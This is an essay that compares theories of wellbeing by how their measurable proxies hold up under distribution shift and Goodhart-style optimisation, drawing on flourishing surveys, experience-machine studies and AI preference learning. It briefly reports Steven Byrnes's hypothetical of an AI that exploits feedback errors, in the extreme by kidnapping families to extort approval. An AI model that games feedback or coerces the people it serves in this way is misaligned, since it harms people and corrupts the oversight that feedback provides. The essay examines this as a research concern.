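# Which theory of wellbeing gives measures that still work in radically new conditions

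## What it means for a measure of wellbeing to hold up in new conditions

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean whatever is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). Wealth, for example, is good as a means, and people hope it will bring them wellbeing. Wellbeing includes more than health, but it is narrower than goodness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and help other people a great deal, though whether it makes the donor's own life better is an open question.

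Governments, charities and designers of AI systems often want to promote wellbeing but can't observe it directly, so they rely on things they can count, such as survey answers, purchases, years of schooling or a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. The *target* is whatever a theory identifies with wellbeing, such as pleasure or satisfied desire, and the *proxy* is the measurable thing that stands in for it. People have learned which proxies to trust by observing lives as they are now, with jobs, ageing bodies and moods that mostly follow events. If some of these features disappeared, a given proxy might stop working, and which proxies still worked might depend on the theory of wellbeing behind them.

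Ease of measurement has already influenced the choice of theory. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, so economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices and price in money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this history explains why desire theories are now dominant. But the fact that preferences are easier to measure is no evidence that wellbeing consists in satisfying them.

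### Four accounts of the target

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into hedonist, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. This classification is now standard, though contested. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, for example, argues for a more expansive one. The capability approach arose separately, in development economics and political philosophy.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. "Pleasure" here means any experience that feels good, whether it comes from a hamburger or from Shakespeare. In the simplest version, Jeremy Bentham's, longer and more intense pleasures count for more.

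Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires actually come true. On this view, someone who wants to have climbed Everest gains nothing from merely believing they have, as Moorhouse, Plant and Houlden explain in *Introduction to the Philosophy of Well-Being* (2020). Some versions count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, and others count only "global" desires about the shape of a whole life.

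Objective-list theorists hold that certain things make a life better even for someone who doesn't enjoy or want them. Knowledge, friendship and health are common entries, and some lists include autonomy.

Supporters of the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen pioneered, understand wellbeing as what people can do and be. A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and a *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has a legal right to vote but lacks the capability because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

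Most scholars regard the capability approach as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of wellbeing. Until someone chooses which capabilities matter, the approach has no definite target, so nobody can say whether its proxies work.

### Two ways for a proxy to fail

A proxy can fail without anyone manipulating it if conditions change and the relation between proxy and target that people learned earlier no longer holds. This is called *distribution shift*. For example, Sameer, Eid and Veenhoven report in *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* (2023) that in poor countries, people who think more about the meaning of life tend to be more satisfied with their lives, while in rich countries they tend to be less satisfied. A ministry in a poor country might notice the local pattern and adopt time spent on such reflection as a proxy for satisfaction. If the country then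 grew rich and came to resemble today's rich countries, more reflection would indicate less satisfaction.

*Proxy collapse* happens when someone tries to raise the proxy and, past some point, the target stops rising with it, or falls. Google treated more hours spent watching YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that the rest of the media is lying to them keep watching YouTube. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) collects several such cases. In one, English hospitals in the 2000s faced targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, left patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures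 showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but when researchers surveyed the patients, 69% said they had been seen in that time.

The general observation is called *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, after central banks had begun to target monetary measures with a stable relation to inflation. In most cases the relation then broke down. Thomas and Uminsky think AI makes the problem more serious, because training a model means optimizing a measure as far as possible.

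David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and describe them mathematically. Selecting for a high score on the proxy may also select for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The relation between the two may change at extreme values. The proxy may accompany the goal without causing it, so that raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Finally, people may game the measure, as the hospitals did.

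Distribution shift and proxy collapse can occur together, because hard optimisation puts people in conditions nobody has observed before. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the link between the proxy and wellbeing would have changed if nobody had been aiming at the proxy. The distinction matters because researchers can measure again and correct the formula after a shift, but after a collapse the corrected formula would be under the same optimisation pressure as the old one.

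### Agreement in the middle, disagreement at the edges

The choice of theory seldom seems urgent in ordinary life, because a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on every plausible account, as Moorhouse and colleagues observe. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) why this agreement is a poor guide to more extreme cases.

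Alexander's first example is physical strength. People with a strong grip usually have strong arms, so we can call a boxer stronger than an eighty-year-old without specifying which kind of strength we mean. But the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arms. Measures of happiness similarly disagree about which regions rank highest. Scandinavia comes first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin America when they ask about positive emotion, and Africa when they ask about meaning.

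Alexander's explanation is that people learn the concept from cases in which positive emotion and satisfaction with life go together. A child hears that the millionaire with the loving family is happy and that the prisoner in chronic pain is sad. After enough such cases the child can use the word "happy", but the cases don't settle which of the two it refers to. One learner ends up with a concept that ranks Finland above Costa Rica, and another with a concept that reverses the order. They may agree about nearly everything else and never notice the difference. Some of Alexander's readers proposed using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the single score that captures the most variation in several measures. Another reader pointed out that the technique cannot show whether positive emotion or satisfaction matters more.

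The weaker the correlation between two measures, the further apart they tend to be at the extremes. If two measures have a straight-line relation and a correlation of *r*, people who score *k* standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average on one will score, on average, only *r* × *k* standard deviations above average on the other. For people three standard deviations above average on one measure, the average score on the other is 2.7 standard deviations above average if the correlation is 0.9, but only about 1.1 if it is 0.36.

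So far the second measure only lags behind the first, but Alexander suspects that the problem is worse in ethics. He illustrates this with a map of train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can board any train. Beyond that stretch, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, a certain sort of utilitarian might consider a universe of nervous tissue in permanent euphoria ideal, while a religious believer would consider it an abomination, nowhere near second best. Anyone choosing a measure of wellbeing should therefore distinguish a weakened link between the measure and wellbeing, which wastes the effort spent raising the measure, from a reversed one, which makes that effort harmful.

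Alexander thinks this is a problem only for people who, like him, believe ethics depends on our own concepts. But even if there is a fact about what wellbeing is, a proxy learned in conditions where different accounts of wellbeing agree can fail to track it in new conditions.

In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey objects that there was never a range of conditions in which meaning and positive emotion rise together. Guzey argues that the most meaningful lives are constant fights against adversity for an important goal, so people give up positive emotion for meaning across the whole range, not only at the extremes. The evidence is anecdotal: a chief executive who feels crushing stress and unusual passion about the same job, and a Vietnam veteran who loved the war and could tell nobody. Guzey then partly withdraws the claim, saying that the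 trade-off disappears when more situations are plotted, and that because no one can survey every possible way to live, people will pick the points that suit their story.

Surveys are better evidence than stories about whether the components conflict. Sameer and colleagues gathered 171 findings from 75 studies of meaning and life satisfaction. Among individuals, the average correlation was +0.36, and it did not clearly differ between measures of mood and measures of overall satisfaction. Guzey's claim of a negative correlation is therefore wrong about people in general. But more than half of those studies covered 15-year-old school pupils, so chief executives and soldiers may still be different.

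Guzey's suspicion has more support in comparisons between countries. The one study in the collection that compared national averages found a correlation of −0.33 between meaning and life satisfaction. The Global Flourishing Study, an annual survey that follows more than 200,000 people, also supports it. Its flourishing score averages twelve questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10, about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues published the first results in *The Global Flourishing Study* (2025). Indonesia had the highest score (8.10) and Japan the lowest (5.89), and Tanzania (7.19) scored slightly higher than Sweden (7.10).

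Tyler VanderWeele, a co-author of the study, described its latest results in the Harvard Gazette interview *The things that money can't buy*. Across all the waves of data, people in richer countries tend to rate their lives overall and their financial security higher, but they tend to report less meaning and lower-quality relationships than people in middle-income countries. The pattern for meaning is reversed within countries, where financially secure people report more of it.

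Poorer countries score higher on positive emotions as well as on meaning, according to Christianity Today, so the measure that diverges from meaning is people's rating of their lives. This is not quite the conflict Guzey had in mind. VanderWeele and colleagues warn that people may interpret questions and response scales differently across languages and cultures, and they do not claim that economic growth lowers meaning. Still, someone who had learned from individuals that money and meaning go together would wrongly predict that richer countries have more meaning.

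The links also vary in strength between countries. In *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025) used the first wave of the same survey and found mostly positive relations among the twelve items. But the average correlation between one item and the rest was 0.67 in Hong Kong and 0.22 in Egypt. A single question would therefore replace all twelve tolerably well in Hong Kong but poorly in Egypt.

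The link between wellbeing and a factor such as age can also change over time. Earlier research found that life satisfaction was high in youth, lower in middle age and high again later. In the 2025 results, young people no longer show that early high, and the composite score is flat from ages 18 to 49 before it rises. A formula that estimated wellbeing from age using the older data would now overestimate young people's wellbeing. We won't know whether their wellbeing will improve as they age until later waves of data are available.

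### Four harder tests

All of this evidence comes from people who live within the present range of human circumstances. Four larger changes would strain the proxies more.

Suppose machines produce plenty and few people need a job. In the 2025 results, employed people averaged 7.20 on the flourishing score and unemployed people 6.51, and VanderWeele and colleagues cite other research suggesting that employment partly causes the difference. But unemployed people today often lose income, and most live among neighbours who have jobs. We don't know how much of the 0.69-point gap would remain without those disadvantages. Two of the survey's twelve questions concern worry about living expenses and about safety, food or housing. Under secure abundance nearly everyone might answer 10, and those questions would no longer distinguish between people.

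At present, a good mood is a fair sign that other things, such as friendships and health, are going well. A drug or implant that set mood directly would break that connection. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined the extreme case, an "experience machine" that gives its users whatever experiences they most value, with no way to tell them from reality.

**AI systems that shape what people want.** Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, and is always freely available. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, the drug makes the addict better off every day, which few people believe. An AI system could change desires more gently. VanderWeele worries that AI friendship and romance weaken people's capacity for human relationships, and potentially their desire for them, though this is not a survey finding. The survey includes the statement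 "My relationships are as satisfying as I would want them to be." Someone who comes to want less from other people can agree with this more strongly while seeing them less.

The data do not cover very long lives or altered minds. The highest age band in the 2025 results begins at 80 and contains 2% of the sample. Very long lives are also a problem for any score that adds up pleasure over time. An old thought experiment compares eighty years of rich human life with the life of an oyster that feels faint pleasure for as long as one likes. If pleasure is simply added up, a long enough oyster life scores higher. Most philosophers assume that one account of wellbeing covers every creature whose life can go well or badly, perhaps including AI systems, while a minority would allow different accounts for different kinds of being. Even if the majority is right, a proxy that works for one kind of mind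 may not work for another. Dogs, for example, presumably have no view of how their lives are going overall, so a rating of life as a whole cannot measure their wellbeing.

### Judging a proxy by its own theory

Discussions of such cases tend to confuse the complaint that a measure is inaccurate with the complaint that the theory of wellbeing behind it is wrong. For example, people with implants that keep them blissful might stop seeing their friends. A critic may say that their high happiness scores prove the measure is broken. A hedonist will answer that the scores are correct, because these people feel wonderful and wellbeing consists in feeling wonderful. The critic is actually objecting to hedonism.

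This comparison therefore tests each proxy against its own theory. A proxy *fails internally* when it departs from what supporters of that theory count as good. If the implant made people report joy that they did not feel, the happiness score would fail internally. If they did feel it, the score would hold up. A rival's objection that pleasure was the wrong target belongs to a separate dispute, which is far from settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the experience machine as a stand-off and criticises the habit of dismissing hedonism after a brief discussion of the example.

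The same rule applies to the other accounts. A desire theorist cannot rely on purchase records to measure wellbeing if people no longer buy what they want. An objective-list theorist who values knowledge cannot rely on exam certificates if candidates can pass without knowing anything, and a capability theorist cannot rely on a statute granting the vote if the polling station is still 200 kilometres away.

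A measure can pass this test even if the theory of wellbeing behind it is wrong. If wellbeing is defined as the answer to a survey question, the survey cannot fail as a proxy, because proxy and target are the same thing. The philosopher Michael Plant has raised a related worry about theories on which only people's chosen desires about their whole lives count. On these theories, people could make their lives go as well as possible by choosing trivial desires, such as the desire to have hair. A survey that recorded them as fully satisfied would be accurate, so if most readers feel that something has gone wrong, as they will, the fault is in the theory.

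A good internal record also does not settle which measure to use. Suppose that meaning is what makes a life go well, and that two agencies are choosing among many programmes. One measures life satisfaction perfectly, while the other measures meaning with a poor questionnaire whose scores correlate at only 0.5 with actual meaning. Assume also that satisfaction and meaning correlate at 0.36, the average that Sameer and colleagues found among individuals. If each agency picks a programme that scores three standard deviations above average on its own measure, the first can expect a gain in meaning of about 1.1 standard deviations and the second a gain of 1.5, so the poor measure of the right target does better. If the questionnaire's correlation were 0.2, the second agency's expected gain would be 0.6, and the agency measuring satisfaction would do more good.

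That second result depends on satisfaction and meaning continuing to rise together. If the correlation moved to −0.33, the figure for national averages, the agency with the perfect instrument would lower meaning by about one standard deviation while its own readings went up. For the agency with the bad questionnaire, the risk depends on the kind of error. If the errors are random noise, choosing high scorers still brings some gain, but if they are gaps that a determined optimiser can find and exploit, the agency will fail even though it has the right target.

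## Hedonism and measures of how life feels

A hedonist would still measure how much pleasure and pain people feel, however radically conditions change. Supporters of an objective list, by contrast, may have to ask whether every item still belongs on it if paid work disappears or people live for a thousand years.

Hedonism also covers any being that can feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), infants seem to have *affect* (feeling good or bad at a given moment) before they have any settled concerns, and dying people seem to keep it after losing theirs. A hedonist can therefore say that a kitten with a bruised leg is worse off without asking what the kitten wants from life. A person's usual mood and small departures from it make up most of how good or bad their life feels, so a proxy that registers only the exciting moments would miss most of that feeling.

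Even if wellbeing consists of the same feelings in new conditions, measures of those feelings may stop working, because they all rely on some link between the feeling and something other people can observe, and that link could change. Hedonists also disagree about what they are trying to measure.

### Pleasure as a feeling and pleasure as an attitude

On the *felt-quality* view, pleasure is part of how an experience feels. On the *attitudinal* view, which the philosopher Fred Feldman defends, pleasure is an attitude towards something, like belief, and need not involve any feeling. A mother who is pleased that her daughter passed an exam has this attitude even if she feels nothing special.

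The main objection to the felt-quality view is that pleasures seem to have no feeling in common. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for one in his own experience and found none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people are bad at inspecting their own feelings. Demanding tasks reduce some of the brain activity that may represent a person's current mood, and trying hard to examine a pleasure may itself be such a task. If so, Sidgwick could have missed a shared feeling that was there. A second objection is that the same touch can delight or distress someone depending on who is touching them. This seems weaker to me than it first looks, since a felt-quality theorist can distinguish the sensation from the pleasure that comes with it.

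The felt-quality and attitudinal views rarely give different verdicts about ordinary minds, because people who feel good usually like what is happening. They could differ about an altered mind. Imagine an implant that produces a warm glow to which its owner is completely indifferent. The owner benefits only on the felt-quality view. A mind that felt nothing but was pleased when its projects succeeded would benefit only on the attitudinal view. A proxy for felt quality has to track how experience feels, while a proxy for attitudes has to track what someone is pleased about, and so also what they believe is happening. Even a brain scan that detected the glow perfectly would be of little use for measuring wellbeing on Feldman's attitudinal view.

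On Bennett Helm's more demanding view, pleasures and pains depend on a person's wider pattern of concerns, which for bodily pain includes concern for an intact body. The encyclopedia's objection is that a terminally ill patient who wants only a quick death may have lost that concern. Helm's view would then imply that the patient could writhe and scream without being in pain, and that morphine would be pointless. Anyone who measured pain this way would first have to learn what people cared about, which radical change might alter.

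### Proxies near the feeling and far from it

The nearest proxy is a report made during the experience. In *experience sampling*, researchers prompt people at random moments of the day, usually by phone, to report how they feel right then. This avoids errors of memory. When people look back on a painful episode, they judge it mostly by its worst moment and how the pain ended, and hardly at all by how long it lasted. Bentham's hedonism counts duration, so remembered ratings would fail by its standard even if everyone answered honestly.

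People absorbed in a task may not notice their mood, and asking them for a momentary report may distract them from whatever they were enjoying. Infants and animals cannot give such reports. Steady scores after a great improvement could mean that feelings have returned to their old level or that people now use the numbers differently.

Expressions and physiology are less direct measures of how life feels. Charles Darwin once heard a child under four define being in good spirits as "laughing, talking, and kissing". He thought this definition would be hard to improve on, and believed that people everywhere express good spirits in the same way. Expressions are useful for measuring feelings in beings that can't speak, though adults can fake them.

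Researchers learn what a pattern of brain activity means largely by comparing it with what people say they feel, so errors in those reports carry over to brain scans. This is true even though a scan is harder to fake than a verbal report and may seem closer to the feeling. Researchers would also have to recalibrate the scan for a heavily altered brain, and if they did not trust that person's reports, they would have little to calibrate it against.

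Circumstances that predict affect, such as income or company, are the most distant proxies for it and often the cheapest to measure, because nobody has to be asked how they feel. They predict affect through a chain of causes. For example, company may improve people's mood by making them feel liked. Suppose company correlates at 0.8 with feeling liked, and feeling liked correlates at 0.7 with mood. If the relations are linear and each step depends only on the one before, the correlations multiply, so company correlates with mood at 0.56. Now suppose a drug sets mood independently of whether people feel liked. The second correlation drops to zero and company no longer predicts mood, though reports of mood could remain as accurate as before.

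This is why measures of circumstances should usually fail before self-reports do under distribution shift. Artificial companions, altered brains and the end of paid work would all change how people's circumstances affect their feelings, but fewer such changes would affect how people report those feelings. One exception would be if admitting to being happy became bad manners. Self-reports would then become less accurate, while time spent with other people would predict mood as well as before.

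### A model that predicts how viewers feel

AI models can predict people's feelings from far more detailed circumstances than their income or who they are with. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict viewers' feelings from videos. They wanted an alternative to watch time, because videos that provoke envy or anger can hold people's attention while making them unhappy.

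The researchers collected short clips from Reddit and Instagram, removed the sound, and recruited about 400 online workers, mostly in the United States. Workers labelled 61,046 clips with the emotions they felt, choosing from a list of 27. They also compared 26,670 of these clips in pairs, judging which clip in each pair was more pleasant. Nine people judged each pair in full, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least eight agreed.

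The model gives each clip *x* a score *f(x)*. It then estimates the probability that clip B is more pleasant than clip A as σ(*f*(B) − *f*(A)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the workers' judgments. This produces a continuous scale of pleasantness without workers rating any clip numerically.

The best version chose the more pleasant clip in 86.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It ordered lists of three or four clips correctly 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Ordering lists is more relevant to a recommendation system, which has to rank thousands of videos. Much of the accuracy came from earlier training on a different task, recognising human actions. Without that training, accuracy on pairs was 63.4%.

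None of this is much evidence about unfamiliar cases. The test clips were new to the model, but they came from the same collection as the training clips, and the researchers had discarded the pairs that people disagreed about. The closest thing to a harder test used CLIP, a general model of images and text that had not been trained on the emotion labels. Its guess was among a clip's three strongest emotions 28.4% of the time, while always guessing "amusement" would have scored 35.7%.

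Models have improved greatly since 2022, and a current one would probably beat all these figures, but the labels are a more persistent limitation. Workers were asked which clip they thought *other workers* would find more pleasant, and to use their own view if unsure. So the model largely learned to predict people's guesses about other people's feelings, and a better model would still be predicting those guesses, only more accurately.

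Mazeika and colleagues also tried predicting pleasantness from the emotions that workers had reported. Using all 27 emotions gave 89.6% accuracy on pairs of clips, while using joy alone gave 51%, barely above chance. The full set of reports beat the video model by only about three percentage points, though the comparison is not entirely clean because the researchers had used the emotion labels to help choose the pairs. So while viewers stay the same, predicting from the videos instead of asking viewers how they feel loses little accuracy. If viewers changed, fresh reports could pick up the difference, but the video model would give every clip the same score as before. The researchers discourage using their data in real products because emotional responses vary with culture and personality.

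### What direct control of mood would break

Someone might watch a film of a funeral while a device keeps them blissful. A model that predicts feelings from the video a person is watching would predict sadness, and we could not tell how they felt from their income or who they were with. If they said they felt wonderful, they would be right. For a hedonist, the video model has failed internally because it gives a low score to someone who is doing well.

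A device that changed people's answers would instead make their reports unreliable, because a user might say nine out of ten while feeling dreadful. Psychologists sometimes get more honest answers by attaching people to a fake lie detector, but this would not help if the device also changed what users believed about their own feelings, because they would already be answering sincerely. Their faces or brain activity might reveal the discrepancy, unless the device altered those too. Rewarding an AI system only for high ratings would not favor the first device over the second.

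Nozick's experience machine is like the first device. A user who seems to be writing a great poem really feels the pleasure of writing one, so a high score is accurate and there is no internal failure. Measures of circumstances go wrong, because a body floating in a tank with no friends and no income looks extremely deprived. Experience sampling would also be awkward because the user could not answer a phone in the outside world, so an observer might have to rely on brain activity alone.

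Some hedonist theories look beyond what is in a person's head, as Weijers (2013) notes in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*. Feldman has set out a version in which a pleasure counts for more if the thing the person is pleased about is true. If a user of the experience machine is pleased about a poem that does not exist, then on this theory even a perfect measure of pleasure would overstate their wellbeing. An accurate proxy would also have to include facts about the world.

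### Whether refusing the machine refutes hedonism

Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, and many philosophers have taken that refusal as proof that something besides pleasure matters. When Weijers put Nozick's original scenario to students, 66 of 79 preferred reality. When Hindriks and Douven used a shorter description, 71% were against the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

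The best-known reply is that these people may just be attached to the life they have. Psychologists call an irrational preference for things as they are *status quo bias*. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes an experiment in which students randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% swapped when offered the other.

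To test this explanation, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He told students they were already in a machine and asked if they wanted to leave. He told some of them nothing about their real lives, some that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, and some that in real life they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

Weijers instead tried to remove bias in either direction. His participants advised a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. The figures for De Brigard's versions are from The Chronicle of Higher Education and Rowland.

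| Choice | Tested by | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | Weijers | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine, reality not described | De Brigard | 24 | 46% |
| Already in the machine, reality is a prison | De Brigard | 24 | 87% |
| Already in the machine, reality is Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | Weijers | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland | 81 | 10% |

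The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the prison version of the reversed machine, in which 13% chose reality. This makes the status quo effect look much larger than it is, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The version that doesn't describe life outside the machine is a fairer comparison. In that version 54% chose reality, about 30 points lower than in Nozick's original, so the status quo probably does matter. But if it were the whole explanation, about 84% should have stayed in the machine, and only 46% did. The samples are also small and came from different groups of students.

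The result for Boris is also mixed. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a set of workshop slides, breaks down the difference of roughly 40 points between Nozick's scenario and the Boris scenario. It attributes 12 points, less than a third of the total, to neutralising status quo bias, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions.

Attachment to particular people may explain more. The slides also report a new survey in which 42% of 140 people said they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept. I don't think this helps hedonists much. Both groups knew that the machine would supply enhanced versions of the people they loved, so the difference apparently arose because some people cared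 about the real ones.

Rowland argues that people who choose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists. They may think reality matters but a large gain in pleasure matters more. When the two lives were equally pleasant, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The survey did not offer the answer that the two lives were equally good, which the encyclopedia describes as a serious mistake. But Rowland had also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

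A better reply for hedonists is that when both lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure, so even someone who thinks reality is very probably worthless should choose it, just in case. Rowland's result is good evidence that few people are certain of hedonism, but it does not measure how much pleasure they would give up for reality. De Brigard still thinks the refusals reflect bias, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. On balance, I think the experiments have removed a decisive argument against hedonism but provided little argument for it.

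These results also count against using people's choices as a proxy for pleasure, as a hedonist might be tempted to do. Most people who read Nozick's scenario turned down what was presumably the more pleasant life. Adding one paragraph about family and friends changed acceptance of a similar offer by 26 points, although the machine offered the same pleasure.

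## Desire satisfaction and measures of what people want

Most people turn down the experience machine, so a hedonist has to treat their choices as a poor guide to how much pleasure a life contains. A desire theorist can say that people who refuse may be choosing the better life, because someone who wants to write a real poem doesn't get what they want by seeming to write one, however pleasant the illusion.

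Desire theories also look well suited to radical change because they don't depend on any particular goods. If paid work disappears, a desire theorist only has to find out what people want instead, which might be a pastime not yet invented. The theory would also apply to an altered or artificial mind, if it wanted things.

A measure still has to track the right desires. The simplest version of the theory counts all of a person's desires. Parfit (1984) objects to this in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. He imagines meeting a sick stranger once and hoping the stranger recovers. If the stranger later recovers and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's own life has hardly gone better. He finds it more plausible to count only desires about one's own life, which he calls the Success Theory. Whether even these desires are satisfied depends on facts beyond the person's own mind. An exile who wanted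 to be a good parent has failed if mistakes in the children's upbringing ruined their lives, even if the exile never finds out.

People can therefore be wrong about whether they have what they want. If artificial companions became hard to tell from human beings, someone who wanted human friends might report complete satisfaction while having none. A hedonist could accept that report as accurate. It would fail by a Success Theorist's own standard, and a better measure would have to check whether the friends were human.

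### Keeping a record or continuing to ask

To satisfy people's desires in new conditions, one can use a record of what they wanted before or keep asking them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has used the phrase "human flourishing" to explain why these two methods might give different answers. When people wonder whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they consider it from different angles and notice how they react. The phrase is largely a synonym for "good", so they apply it to whatever still seems good after that reflection, and the concept extends to new cases almost by definition.

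Suppose designers find the same concept inside an AI system and make it the system's fixed goal. The system has learned the concept's associations but lacks the reactions people rely on when those associations conflict. For instance, a treatment that ended grief would fit the association of flourishing with happiness but conflict with its association with love. Byrnes expects such a system to make mistakes that people would find surprisingly blatant.

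One commenter replied that even current models extend human moral judgement to new situations better than Byrnes allowed. The commenter guessed that Byrnes's own verdicts on possible futures, after a day's reflection, would be closer to those of the model Claude 4 Opus than to those of most people. Byrnes answered that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a model that judges such futures well is still judging situations like those in its training data. He thinks today's language models are basically fine, and worries about a future kind of AI that learns less from imitating people. Models have improved a good deal since this exchange, which strengthens the commenter's claim for situations that people have written about, but nobody can test it on situations that no one has imagined.

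Desire theorists face a further problem, because a model may predict moral judgement in general but fail to predict what a particular person wants. If the commenter is right, a model that matched Byrnes's judgement would be wrong about most other people.

Asking people again avoids that problem, but Byrnes points out that a system which keeps adjusting its goals to fit human feedback will learn to exploit errors in the feedback. In his extreme example, it kidnaps people's families to extort approval. If the system stops adjusting, it has to rely on a concept that it may extend wrongly to new situations, and Byrnes offers no solution to this dilemma.

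A record of people's choices might apply to more new situations if it also contained their reasons, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes. For example, a traveller might always take the train instead of flying. Her past journeys wouldn't be enough to predict whether she would board an electric aircraft, because she may have been avoiding emissions or she may be afraid of heights. In the paper's model, people evaluate each option by several separate values, weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then choose. A system that had learned the traveller's values could apply them to the new aircraft. It would be less reliable at predicting how she would weigh them, since she might care less about emissions once energy was clean.

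### What choices, ratings and prices assume

To infer desires from choices, an observer needs a theory of how people make mistakes. AI researchers often use a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which people usually choose what they prefer and sometimes slip. For two options A and B with utilities *U(A)* and *U(B)*, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*U(A)* − *U(B)*)))

where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If A is better by 1 unit and β is 1, people choose A 73% of the time. If β is 3, they choose it 95% of the time. But they would also choose it 95% of the time if β were 1 and A were better by 3 units. Choices alone reveal only the product of reliability and strength of desire. If good advice from AI made everyone's choices more consistent, an observer who assumed that β was constant would conclude that people had come to want things more.

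Real mistakes are also less random than this model implies. For example, people react to how an option is worded, and they misjudge small probabilities. It is hard to learn people's biases along with their desires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out the hypothesis that people consistently choose what they want least.

Ratings avoid some of this because people can rate options they cannot obtain. But a rating depends on the question people are asked. People who rate AI responses for training usually judge something narrow, such as how well a response follows instructions. A model of those judgements is a reasonable guide within that task. It does not represent what a user wants over months or years, and a user may later regret giving an instruction that the AI followed perfectly.

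Willingness to pay puts very different desires on one scale. It assumes that a dollar means about the same to everyone, which is false when incomes differ. Someone with $100 who offers $10 for a medicine may want it far more than a millionaire who offers $1,000. Under radical change, past prices also can't measure desire for new goods, since nobody can have paid for a good before it existed.

### Inferring the value of new goods from the value of staying alive

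Philip Trammell and Charles Jones have tried to get around that last weakness. Pethokoukis quotes their example of Nathan Rothschild in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. A new kind of good would have helped him far more than extra carriages. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) shows that national income can even rank an economy with new goods below a worse-off economy without them. In its model, an economy that produces only food grows at 5% a year forever. If its inhabitants invent string quartets, which musicians can't make much more efficiently over time, spending gradually shifts to music and growth falls towards 1%. Measured output ends up lower than it would have been with food alone, although people are better off.

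Their alternative starts from the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which economists infer from how much money people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year. A group of 10,000 such workers would receive $10 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. Anything that makes life more worth living, including a good that has only just appeared, should make people less willing to risk death.

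The VSL is an amount of money, so it also rises when an extra dollar matters less to people. Trammell and Jones write it as

VSL = *W* / *u′*

where *W* is the utility a person expects from the rest of their life and *u′* is the utility of one more dollar of spending. Nobody can observe *u′*, but saving reveals how fast it changes. If savings earn interest at rate *i*, and people discount future utility at rate *ρ*, they will move spending between years until the utility of a dollar falls by *i* − *ρ* a year. The growth rate of lifetime utility is then

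growth of *W* = growth of VSL + *ρ* − *i*

Inflation needs no separate correction, because nominal figures go into both the VSL and the interest rate.

Between 1940 and 2024 the American VSL grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars. Trammell and Jones assume a discount rate of 1% and use an average interest rate of 4.7%, so lifetime utility grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year. Over 84 years, lifetime utility grew by a factor of e^(0.023 × 84), or about 6.9. A conventional calculation, which feeds consumption into a fixed utility function, gives a factor of 1.9.

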